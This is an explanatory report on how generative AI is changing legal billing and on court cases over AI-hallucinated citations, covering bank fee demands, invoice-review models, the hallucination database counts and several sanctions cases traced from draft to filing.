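The Financial Times reported around the start of September 2026 that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup had asked their law firms for a share of the savings from AI. HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*, which relays the report, attributes the demands to people with knowledge of the matter. The evidence for Goldman's request is weaker because only executives at Citigroup and Morgan Stanley also spoke on the record.

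The three banks want different things:

- **Goldman Sachs** has asked firms to disclose how much time AI is saving them, and expects to share in the savings.
- **Citigroup** has begun asking firms to bid for work and to explain in their bids how much they save through AI. Adam Meshel, its global head of legal, expects costs "to come down significantly per transaction" and a new working model within about a year.
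- **Morgan Stanley** plans to put most of its outside legal work out to competitive bidding and alternative fees, such as fixed fees, by the end of 2026. Eric Grossman, its general counsel, called top lawyers' pay model "extraordinarily unstable".

Goldman's approach depends most on the firms' honesty, because a firm that reports a smaller saving has less to share. Firms bidding for Citigroup's work are instead tempted to promise large savings in order to win, and cutting back on checking is an easy way to save. Morgan Stanley's fixed fees would remove the need to estimate savings, but firms would have to pay for their own verification.

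Rising rates explain some of the banks' impatience. HRD cites the legal technology company Persuit for an average associate rate of $798 an hour at the largest US firms, up 33% since 2023, which implies a rate of about $600 then. A task that took an associate 20 hours in 2023 cost $12,000, which now buys 15 hours. AI therefore has to remove a quarter of the associate's time, roughly what it saved the students in the Minnesota and Michigan trial, to keep the bill the same. A firm could pass on every hour AI saved without reducing the client's bill, so an unchanged bill would not prove the accusation in the title of LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026).

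HRD quotes no law firm in reply, but it does quote Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms for Citi. She hasn't yet seen a formal, firm-wide shift to alternative fees, but thinks one is likely, with fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for complex work.

9fin, a financial news service, asked law firm partners about similar requests from large clients, which it didn't name. A restructuring partner said the question of AI savings was "in almost every pitch I see". Another senior partner asked, "How should I know how much time I didn't spend doing something?" That answer is convenient but also reasonable, because hours that nobody worked leave no record and last year's motion is only a rough guide to this year's. A firm could still compare the median hours for a common type of motion in 2022 with the median now, and a bank that hires dozens of firms could make the same comparison across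 all of them without asking the firms.

Law firm leaders elsewhere report the same pressure. Legal Futures' *AI leading to "radical shift" in client expectations* describes 16 interviews with leaders at firms including Hogan Lovells and Baker McKenzie, in which lower fees came first among clients' new expectations. The Positive Group, a behavior-change consultancy, conducted the interviews and could gain business if firms think they have to change.

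### Software that reads the bills

A legal department can use AI to check whether each line of an invoice follows its billing guidelines. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this on 50 invoices with 492 line items, some from real clients with the names removed and some invented. Nine experienced reviewers decided which charges broke the guidelines, and the researchers treated their consensus as the right answer. Lawyers and billing specialists then reviewed random subsets of the invoices, and six language models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, reviewed the same material.

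| Measure | Best human group | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision to approve or dispute an invoice | 72% | 92% |
| F-score for spotting individual bad charges | 43% | 81% |
| Average time per invoice | 195 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Average cost per invoice | $4.17 | About 1 cent or less |

Gemini had an F-score of 81%, while the other five models scored between 52% and 64%. GPT-4o was the fastest and tied with Gemini at 92% on whole invoices, which would mean 46 right out of 50. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the prompts to improve accuracy. If they did so on the same 50 invoices, these models would do somewhat worse on new invoices, though newer models would probably do better.

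The nine experts mostly agreed on which charges to dispute but not on why. Their agreement on reasons had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers also had to say whether they would dispute each invoice in practice, given factors such as the relationship with the firm. They reversed their initial judgments about 20% of the time, and their agreement with the experts rose from 72% to 78%. Some of the apparent human error in the study is probably tact, or knowledge that the software lacks.

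All five authors work for Onit, which sells software for managing legal spending. Onit advises legal departments to write guidelines with hard thresholds and to let AI interpret and enforce them automatically, so it gains if readers believe the results. The saving of about $4 an invoice is trivial next to most legal bills. The commercial case for the software depends on how many more bad charges it catches, and the models differed most on that measure.

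This kind of review does little about the problems that AI creates, because the software checks only how the work is described. It can catch clerical work billed at a lawyer's rate, or an entry that lumps several tasks together, but an invoice for 14 hours of plausible research looks the same whether the brief needed 14 hours or 8. Firms can also run the same check before they send the bill. In *4 Tips For Using AI To Max Fee Awards*, three lawyers at Crowell & Moring recommend using AI to find vague or clerical entries in time to correct them (McKinstry, Howington and Strickland, 2026). If both sides do this, invoices will be better written but not necessarily more accurate.

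Strict automatic enforcement of billing guidelines could discourage verification. The sample guidelines in the Onit study treat clerical work and excessive research as unauthorized. Confirming that 40 cases exist could count as clerical work, and reading them again could count as excessive research. A firm that expects the software to reject those entries will relabel them or stop doing the work. Clients would learn more by using the software to compare several firms' invoices for the same type of motion. A firm that still takes 20 hours when the others take 8 would stand out, although it might be the only one reading the cases.

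### When a judge sets the fee

Each party to an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, but some statutes and contracts make the loser pay the winner's reasonable fees. McKinstry and colleagues explain that New York judges calculate these fees with the lodestar method, which multiplies a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable hourly rate. The party seeking fees has to justify both. Courts often cut awards for vague records, clerical tasks billed at lawyers' rates or too many lawyers, and reductions of 20–30% are common when the party won only some of its arguments.

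In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), a mother had won special education services for her child, and the Cuddy Law Firm asked a federal court for $113,485 in fees. The firm cited ChatGPT as a "cross-check" on its hourly rates. Judge Paul Engelmayer called this "utterly and unusually unpersuasive", according to Legal Dive, and awarded $53,050, which was $1,250 less than the department had originally offered. He found both the rates and the hours excessive for the work and cut them for reasons unrelated to AI.

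Engelmayer had two objections to the ChatGPT evidence. The first was that the tool had invented cases in other lawsuits. Better models weaken that objection, and the judge left room for a "paradigm shift" in the tool's reliability. The second, which better models don't weaken, was that the firm hadn't disclosed its prompts or whether the answer took account of earlier decisions rejecting the firm's rates.

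The harder question is whether a judge should cut the hours of a lawyer who could have used AI and didn't. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), years before ChatGPT, Justice Whitten of Ontario reduced the winning side's costs and remarked that AI would no doubt have shortened counsel's preparation. The lodestar method leaves room for the same argument in the United States because it counts only reasonable hours, so a judge could cut hours without finding that the lawyer did anything unethical.

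The opponent is well placed to make the argument because it has to pay the bill and its own lawyers have just done similar work on the same case. It can offer their hours for comparison if it is willing to disclose them. A client reviewing an ordinary invoice has no such comparison. If the lawyers who answered the brief spent 8 hours and the winner claims 20, the judge has at least one real figure to compare with the claim.

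Until judges accept that argument, fee awards favor lawyers who don't use AI. A civil rights lawyer who writes the example brief by hand can ask for $6,000 more than one who uses AI. Perlin proposes charging a higher rate, but lawyers seeking fee awards can't do that because courts measure rates against what comparable lawyers charge.

Courts that cut hours will also have to decide how to treat time spent checking. Having both a partner and an associate read the cited cases may look like excessive staffing, even though a court that sanctions fake citations would want them to do so. The lawyers preparing the fee application have a clearer incentive to use AI. New York courts don't award fees for the application itself unless the contract very clearly provides for them, so the winner pays for every hour spent on it. McKinstry and colleagues suggest using AI to sort the time records and build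 the tables, and warn that lawyers must check the results against the original records before they sign.

### A firm that sells AI work at fixed prices

Some new firms avoid disputes over hours by charging fixed prices. Garfield.Law, an English firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized in 2025, uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. At launch, its prices started at £2 for a reminder letter. The client approves each step, and the firm's solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces. The system doesn't propose case law, which removes the risk of invented citations and the slowest part of checking.

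Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded the firm, planned to check every document himself at first and only a sample later. Sampling is almost unavoidable at £2 a letter, which pays for 36 seconds of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour. The fees from 20 letters pay for 12 minutes, enough to read one of them properly. A solicitor who reads one letter in 20 will miss 95% of the letters that demand the wrong amount. But a debtor who gets such a letter is likely to notice and complain, and the mistake may cost a few hundred pounds. A firm that sold wills or leases this way would have no debtor to catch its mistakes, which could go unnoticed for years.

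## Counts of AI errors in court filings

When a court filing cites a fake case, the judge may write about it in a decision, so there is often a public record. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, has collected these decisions in a database since April 2025. Most published figures on AI errors in court come from it.

### What the database includes

The AI Hallucination Cases database lists court decisions, not filings. It includes a decision if the court discussed a party's use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that the party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and calls this a judgment call. The errors include invented cases, false quotations, citations of repealed laws, and real cases cited for something the court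 never held.

Not every entry in the database records a punishment. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and found 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, and others were warnings or orders to explain. For 321 of the 587, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied", which suggests that the court inferred the use of AI from the errors. A few of those errors may be ordinary human mistakes, since lawyers also misquoted cases before chatbots existed.

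Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get, but it is uneven even there. In June 2026 his database had about 720 federal cases and 340 state ones, UNC Law Library reports, although state courts hear far more lawsuits. The likely reason is that federal opinions are easier to search.

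Two other American counts are of similar size. Lexis and Westlaw put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected fake citations, and by that same month Lexis had flagged 889 and Westlaw 797, against Charlotin's 1,058 for the United States. This suggests that Charlotin isn't exaggerating, but all three counts depend on a court having mentioned the problem in writing. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a separate British list that includes suspected cases and reached 100 in October.

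### Fast growth, then a possible fall

The database held 116 cases on May 25, 2025 (Willison, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in late December, about 90% of them decided in 2025. The total reached 2,184 on October 10, 2026, and Robert gives 2,334 as of November 23.

Growth may now be slowing. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the slowdown largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but Liu and colleagues found that citations from the free versions of ChatGPT released up to late 2025 did not steadily improve.

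Some of the fall comes from delays in recording cases. Robert's quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Bloomberg Government had found only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin later added more than 230 older decisions. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2026 will probably rise in the same way. But Charlotin is also adding cases more slowly, at about 3.4 a day between October 10 and November 23, compared with five or six a day in December 2025. That could mean fewer errors or less searching. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

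The errors may also be getting harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Citation-checking software can remove nearly all the nonexistent cases from a firm's briefs, and those are the easiest errors for a judge to notice. If nobody then reads the real cases, the count of errors falls even though the firm is still skipping the slower part of verification.

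### Lawyers and people without lawyers

In Vaquill's count of October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves (pro se litigants). These entries have nothing to do with how lawyers charge, because pro se litigants don't bill for their time. Many also can't afford the databases where they could look up a case. The worldwide total of 2,184 was nearly four times the number of US entries involving lawyers, so citing it as a measure of carelessness in American law firms overstates the problem.

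The number of pro se errors may also grow because more people are suing without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million federal civil filings, suggests that generative AI may be helping more people write complaints and get into court.

The fall in 2026 doesn't yet show up among American lawyers. Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) reports 256 US lawyer cases for 2026 up to July 27, or about 1.2 a day. By October 10 the number for the year was 361, which is about 1.4 more a day since July 27, though some of the later additions may be older decisions. The figures for earlier years were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025.

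The database also gives a rough idea of what getting caught costs. Of the 587 US lawyer entries, 158 record a payment of more than $1, including awards of the other side's legal fees. The median payment is $3,000, compared with the $50,000 loss assumed in the earlier 20-hour example. If a fixed-fee firm risked only $3,000, skipping a $2,000 check would save money on average whenever the chance of being caught was below 67%. Any further deterrent has to come from professional discipline, lost clients and embarrassment, for which the database gives no dollar value.

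### Which firms appear in the database

The database doesn't record the size of a lawyer's firm, so in October 2025 the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn looked it up for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Pfefferkorn downloaded the US entries involving lawyers or paralegals and removed a duplicate and two entries that were really about pro se litigants, which left 114 cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Pfefferkorn read the orders and court records to identify which side had filed the errors and which firm was responsible, then took the number of lawyers from firm websites and directories.

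Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total came to 129 firms and government offices.

| Size | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solo practice | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

The errors came from the plaintiff's lawyers in 64 of the 114 cases (56%) and from the defendant's in 35 (31%). The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcies and family cases. Five lawyers, all solo or at small firms, account for 12 of the cases, and one of them had four within 30 days. Pfefferkorn guessed that some lawyers were solo, usually because they had no website and a firm name like "Law Office of Jane Smith".

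No one appears to have repeated this count in 2026, when the database held about five times as many US lawyer cases. Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases but studied how lawyers behaved after the error came to light. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* argues that the cases now come from firms of all sizes and mentions one at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, but a single case doesn't show that the proportions have changed.

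### Why the pattern doesn't point to hourly billing

Large corporate firms, which bill mostly by the hour, hardly appear in the counts. They should appear often if hourly billing were the main cause of unchecked AI work. Many plaintiff's lawyers work on contingency, and many small practices charge fixed fees for at least some of their work. Under both arrangements the firm pays for its own checking, so the pattern seems to match the 20-hour example.

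Error counts by firm size are weak evidence about the effect of hourly billing, because the database doesn't record how the lawyer was paid. Small firms also bill by the hour, and flat fees are rare in civil litigation. Firm size is a poor guide to fees even among the largest firms. Morgan & Morgan, one of the two largest in Pfefferkorn's sample, is a personal injury firm that works mainly on contingency.

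The type of dispute is another hint about how the lawyers billed. In Vaquill's count, the most common types among the US lawyer entries were contract (135), tort, meaning injuries and similar wrongs (76), civil rights (68) and employment (61). Plaintiffs often hire lawyers on contingency in the last three, while contract disputes are more often hourly work. But the figures include defense lawyers, who usually bill by the hour in all four.

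Small practices also differ from large ones in ways unrelated to fees. Whether they bill by the hour or work on contingency, solo lawyers may have no colleague to read a draft and may use a free chatbot because a research subscription costs too much. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

Fees could also affect which side's errors get caught. A defense firm that bills by the hour is paid to look up the cases in a plaintiff's brief, while a plaintiff's lawyer on contingency earns nothing extra for checking the defense's. Fake citations in plaintiffs' briefs may therefore be more likely to be found, which would raise the plaintiffs' 56% even if both sides made the same number of mistakes.

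### The missing base rate

Firms with 25 lawyers or fewer made up 90% of Pfefferkorn's sample, but that doesn't make them more careless. It depends on how many of all court filings they produce, and nobody seems to have measured that. If *s* is the small firms' share of the errors and *p* is their share of the filings, their error rate is

(*s* / (1 − *s*)) ÷ (*p* / (1 − *p*))

times that of larger firms. With *s* at 90%, the first part is 9. If small firms produce half of all filings, the second part is 1, and their error rate is 9 times as high. If they produce 80%, the second part is 4, and it is 2.25 times as high.

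| Small firms' share of all filings | Their error rate compared with larger firms' | The same, if their errors are twice as likely to be caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 times | 4.5 times |
| 80% | 2.25 times | 1.1 times |
| 90% | Equal | Half |
| 95% | About half | About a quarter |

The last column adjusts for differences in how likely firms are to be caught. If small firms produce 80% of filings and their errors are twice as likely to end up in a decision, they are only slightly more careless than large firms. The figure of 9 is uncertain because the sample had only 13 larger firms and government offices. Six more would have lowered it to about 6.

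The comparison between small and larger firms also depends on whether errors are counted per filing or per citation. Suppose small firms make 90% of the errors and produce 80% of filings, but cite 10 cases in each filing while larger firms cite 40. Each group then produces half of all citations, so the small firms' error rate is 2.25 times as high per filing and 9 times as high per citation. The best denominator for studying the effect of billing would be the number of filings drafted with AI, but courts seldom know which filings those are.

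A researcher could estimate the small firms' share by drawing 500 briefs at random from court dockets and looking up the size of each signer's firm, as Pfefferkorn did. Running the same briefs through a citation checker would be even more useful, because it would find errors that no one had caught.

### What the counts leave out

A mistake reaches the database only if someone notices it and raises it with the court, the judge discusses it at some length, and Charlotin finds the decision. Clio describes a lawyer who found fake citations in opposing counsel's brief and warned him privately. He threatened her with sanctions, then refiled a corrected brief about a week later without comment, so no judge had to write about the fake citations.

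If people noticed half of all errors and raised half of those, judges wrote about half of the errors raised, and Charlotin found 80% of those decisions, the database would hold one error in ten. Its 587 entries involving US lawyers would then represent about 5,900 errors. These shares are invented, and no one knows the real ones.

Clio compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or one in about 41,000. It notes that some errors go uncaught and that most of those lawsuits may not have involved AI. Many also never produce a brief that cites a case, such as debt claims that the defendant ignores. The relevant figure for a lawyer deciding whether to check an AI draft is the chance of being caught if it is filed unchecked, which is far higher. At the error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a 40-case brief will very probably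 contain a fake case. If one in ten briefs with a fake case led to a decision, the chance of being caught would be a little over 9%.

The counts also miss errors in memos, contracts and other work that never goes to court. Lawyers have less reason to check this work because no opponent is looking for mistakes in it. A client may later sue the firm over an error, but by then it may be hard to show that AI caused it.

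A brief can pass every citation check without a lawyer having thought about it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), by the litigators Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer, describes several filings from their opponents. One brief cited only real cases but relied on a declaration that didn't exist and made arguments unrelated to the facts of the dispute. Another cited authorities from Swick and Ganer's own briefs as support for the opposite conclusion.

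Swick and Ganer inferred that AI had written these filings, and they were judging their own opponents. They say it is much harder to prove that a lawyer had no input into a brief than to prove that a cited case doesn't exist. A judge may reject such a brief's arguments without mentioning AI. The decision then doesn't qualify for the database, even though the client may lose the motion and still pay for the lawyer's hours.

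## Sanctions cases traced from draft to signature

A judge who suspects that AI invented a citation usually issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyers to explain in writing why the court shouldn't punish them. Their answers, often sworn, can reveal who drafted a filing, who edited it and who signed it without checking it, which counts of faulty filings don't show. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely known case, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers whose brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers in the cases below had that warning, and several worked at firms with a written AI policy. These cases have unusually full records or involve prominent firms, so they show how checking can fail but not how often.

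### When a senior lawyer supplies the citations

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, traces two motions almost hour by hour. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former commissioner of the Alabama Department of Corrections, and the law firm Butler Snow represented Dunn. In May 2025 the firm filed one motion for permission to question Johnson under oath and another to make him answer written questions and hand over documents. William Cranford, "of counsel" at the firm (neither an associate nor a partner), drafted both and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner and assistant head of the practice group, asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two points and added the results to the drafts without looking any of them up.

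Reeves sent back the second motion at 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Cranford corrected grammar and typing errors, and later told the judge that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, the head of the practice group, never read the first motion. He looked over the second on Sunday evening, mostly the facts and headings, and approved it about fifteen minutes after receiving it. Cranford signed and filed both. The motions contained five bad citations, some to cases that don't exist and others to real cases on unrelated subjects, such as a criminal sentence.

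Lunsford explained that in his group the lawyer who adds a citation is responsible for its accuracy. That is a sensible division of work when lawyers find cases in a database or take them from earlier briefs. But Reeves could get a case from ChatGPT without reading it, and since he didn't tell the others, they kept assuming he had read it. Since June 2023 Butler Snow had required written permission from a practice group leader for this kind of research, along with full checks by traditional methods. Reeves admitted he knew the policy and hadn't followed it.

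Johnson's lawyers reported the citations to the court eight days after the first motion, and Judge Manasco searched for the cases herself before ordering an explanation. She publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, she also made them send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at the firm. Manasco chose these penalties because she thought modest fines had failed to deter other lawyers. She did not sanction the firm, which she found had taken reasonable precautions, or two lawyers who were named on the motions but had not worked on them.

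The judge also had trouble finding a rule to punish the lawyers under. Rule 11 exempts discovery motions, and Alabama's version of Rule 3.3 forbids only knowing falsehoods. She relied instead on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which required her to find conduct equivalent to bad faith. A lawyer who signs a routine discovery motion therefore makes no Rule 11 certification, although judges can still punish fake citations in it.

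Alabama Daily News' *Lawmakers, ADOC discuss legal fees* reported that Lunsford charged the corrections department $195 an hour, under contracts that capped the total. The Alabama Legislature's *Contract Review Manual* lists the same figure as the governor's hourly rate for legal contracts. In *Other states settle cases, Alabama writes big checks*, Burkhalter, a researcher for the advocacy group Alabama Appleseed, put the state's payments to Lunsford for defending the prison system at $48.8 million, and the total at $86.8 million if a requested increase went through. The sanctions order gives no rate for the Johnson case, but Lunsford told the judge that he was responsible for all the firm's corrections work and that his name was on all the current state contracts for it.

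Butler Snow promised that the state would pay nothing for the bad motions, the sanctions proceedings or the clean-up. As part of the clean-up, it hired another firm, Morgan, Lewis & Bockius, where 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more fabrications. At ten minutes a citation, the check would have taken 400 hours and cost $400,000 at $1,000 an hour, about the average standard rate at the largest firms. The actual bill isn't public, but it was probably far larger than any fine the court would have imposed.

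Butler Snow kept the client, though. A lawyer for the state attorney general told Manasco that Lunsford remained its "counsel of choice", and Manasco complained that sanctions have little effect when a client knows of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer anyway. The Alabama Political Reporter opinion article *Proposed ADOC contract will breathe new life into an old controversy* (2026) describes a new $200,000 contract with Butler Snow that the corrections department put before a legislative committee a year after the sanctions.

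### A supervisor who didn't read the brief

Lenden Webb, who runs a small California firm, was sanctioned for an associate's error in a brief Webb hadn't opened. The firm represented Anthony Hill, a former in-house lawyer at the software company Workday, who was suing Workday for discrimination. In July 2025 the two sides filed a joint letter about a discovery dispute. The associate, Katherine Cervantes, signed Hill's part, which cited a case that doesn't exist and misdescribed a real one.

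In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Peter Kang sanctioned Cervantes and ordered Webb to respond as well. Kang found that the source of the fake citation was still unclear, but that the cited law had clearly not been read. Webb later linked the error to CoCounsel, the AI tool sold with the Westlaw legal database. Webb had read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy, but told the judge that a sales representative had said there was "no way" the program could hallucinate.

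Webb's defense was mostly that he trusted Cervantes, whom he had trained and who had worked for him for seven years, and that he had neither researched nor drafted the letter. He skipped the first hearing for a deposition in another case because he thought the judge's order wasn't meant for him. On April 28, 2026, Kang, writing for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), ordered Webb to personally pay $1,001, take four hours of classes and circulate the order within the firm. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) calls the case apparently rare because the judge punished Webb mainly for failing to supervise.

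Webb's firm now uses citation-checking software, and staff must read every cited case. Kang was still uneasy because Webb had described no new procedure for personally checking the briefs filed under his name. Neither the order nor the parts of Webb's declarations that Kang quotes include Hill's fee arrangement. Employees who sue often hire lawyers on contingency, so Hill may have done the same, but that is a guess.

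### When two firms share a brief

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Jackie Lacey's lawyers came from Ellis George and the much larger K&L Gates, and each firm thought the other had done the checking. The order, filed in 2025, has the lawyers' sworn declarations attached. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle the discovery disputes. He asked both sides for a short extra brief on whether he should privately inspect some of State Farm's documents.

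Trent Copeland of Ellis George, by his own account the most senior lawyer on the team, used several AI tools to write an outline with case citations, and emailed it to K&L Gates on April 9, 2025, without mentioning the AI. An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a draft, adding and verifying cases from Westlaw. He didn't check the cases in the outline because he assumed that Copeland's firm, where he used to work and whose standards he trusted, already had. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft over the weekend, and Copeland confirmed on Sunday that his firm would finalize and file it. The partner "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include a citation check. Copeland assumed that somebody had already done one.

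The brief was due at noon on Monday. Copeland's assistant noticed that the team was working from several drafts, and then had trouble uploading the file. About nine of the filed brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. K&L Gates had blocked lawyers without special training from using legal AI tools, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access to them. The block couldn't stop AI-written research from reaching the firm in an email from a trusted colleague.

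Wilner found the errors himself when he looked up the brief's authorities, which he had found persuasive. State Farm's lawyers had no chance to reply to the brief because both sides filed at the same time. Wilner emailed Lacey's team about two citations he couldn't find, and the associate thanked him and sent a corrected version. It still contained about half a dozen AI errors and didn't mention AI. Wilner considered this resubmission perhaps the worst part. He threw out Lacey's briefs on the issue, refused the discovery she had asked for, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of that, $26,100 covered his own fees, and $5,000 went toward the nearly $25,000 that State Farm's lawyers had reported spending. Lacey didn't have to pay, and Wilner punished none of the lawyers individually because he accepted their apologies.

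The order and declarations include State Farm's legal costs but not what Lacey paid her own lawyers. If she paid by the hour, a full check at both firms would have looked like duplicate work on her bill. After Wilner demanded an explanation, Copeland, the partner and the associate each checked every citation within three days, so the work was manageable.

Local counsel face the same problem with less time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware federal magistrate judge's ruling on a brief from the year before that contained AI-generated authorities. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

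Other judges have been less forgiving. As Kang recounts in the Webb order, an Oklahoma federal judge in *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025) sanctioned three supervising lawyers. One was local counsel, and the judge wrote that his or her name gave the pleadings "a presumption of legitimacy that they did not deserve". Local counsel who can't predict which view a judge will take would be wise to insist on seeing a draft earlier, even if the client then has to pay for more than an hour or two of reading.

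### Policies and second reviews that failed

Cassie Preston, a lawyer in the Atlanta office of the large national firm Gordon Rees, represented Progressive Perfusion, which had supplied services for heart surgery to a bankrupt Alabama hospital and wanted its unpaid bills treated as a priority. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025) describes how Judge Christopher Hawkins questioned her legal authorities at two hearings in July 2025 and ruled against her client. She then filed a motion to reconsider that contained invented quotations and citations. The firm had rules that should have prevented this, but she was working alone.

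The hospital's lawyers and a lender's lawyers listed the errors and suggested that AI was responsible. Hawkins had already become suspicious and checked the motion himself. Less than ninety minutes before the hearing, Preston responded with two more filings, one of which reused a fabricated quotation. When Hawkins asked whether anyone had used generative AI, she said no one had and that a younger attorney had started the draft.

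In *Cassie Preston's Response to Order to Show Cause*, Preston (2025) admitted that she had known about the AI use and had falsely denied it out of fear. The person who used it was neither Preston nor an associate. She had taken the case as a favor to an old friend who owned the company, though she had little bankruptcy experience and already had a heavy caseload and serious personal difficulties. She normally checked citations on Westlaw but hadn't done so here, and she didn't consult the firm's bankruptcy group.

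Gordon Rees (2025) told the court that its management first heard of the problem after Hawkins ordered an explanation on August 28. The firm then paid the lender's lawyers $35,227.20 and the hospital's $20,494, the full amounts they had requested. A partner also reviewed a list of about 2,700 documents Preston had prepared and found a hallucinated citation in a Georgia case as well. Hawkins imposed no further sanction on the firm but, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*, ordered it to give its lawyers the opinion and its new policies and to confirm they had received them. He reprimanded Preston and withdrew her permission to appear in his court.

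The opinion gives no details of the fee Progressive agreed to pay, but it includes the firm's June 2023 AI policy, which required lawyers to verify AI output and prohibited them from charging clients for work product that AI had created. The ban resembles a client's refusal to pay for AI drafting, though it isn't clear whether it covered time spent checking the draft. Preston didn't mention the policy as a reason for her denial, but a firm that wants to know who is using AI shouldn't make lawyers give up the fee when they admit using it.

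Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing errors in the New York bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner flagged them, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to the judge on April 18, 2026, that lawyers hadn't followed the firm's AI policy. A separate review of the citations also failed, missing both the AI's errors and others that appeared to come at least partly from human mistakes.

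The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use its AI tools, and the firm tracks who has finished. Dietderich's letter, as reported, doesn't identify the drafter, the tool or the reviewer, and neither report mentions fees. The review missed human errors as well as AI ones, so it may have been too quick, which is plausible for an emergency motion. The firm apologized and rechecked its other filings in the case.

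### The reasons lawyers give judges

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records from dozens of cases, found through Charlotin's database, in which a lawyer had offered an explanation. Lawyers most often blamed an assistant. A Texas lawyer said a law clerk had used AI without his knowledge on a day when the regular assistant was away. In New York, a clerk had drafted a filing after searching Google, and the lawyer, whose husband had recently died, hadn't checked the citations.

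Several lawyers said they were short of time. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief asked a paralegal to write it and said there was no time to review the draft carefully. A South Carolina lawyer cited haste and a naive understanding of the technology. Michigan lawyers said that losing their internet connection disrupted their usual checks on a night when they had to file about 1,500 pages of exhibits by midnight. 404 Media also found lawyers who described pressure from their firms and the industry to be more productive and take on more cases.

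Several lawyers had bought the draft from someone outside the firm. In Hawaii a lawyer paid a fellow attorney by the day. In Arizona counsel relied on an experienced "brief writer". A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free hired a contract paralegal at his own expense, then filed the draft without reviewing the authorities it cited. A contractor who earns a flat sum for a brief has the same reasons as a fixed-fee firm to use AI and skip the check, and has less of a reputation with the court to protect. Except in Hawaii, 404 Media doesn't report how these contractors' pay was set, so flat fees are only a possible explanation.

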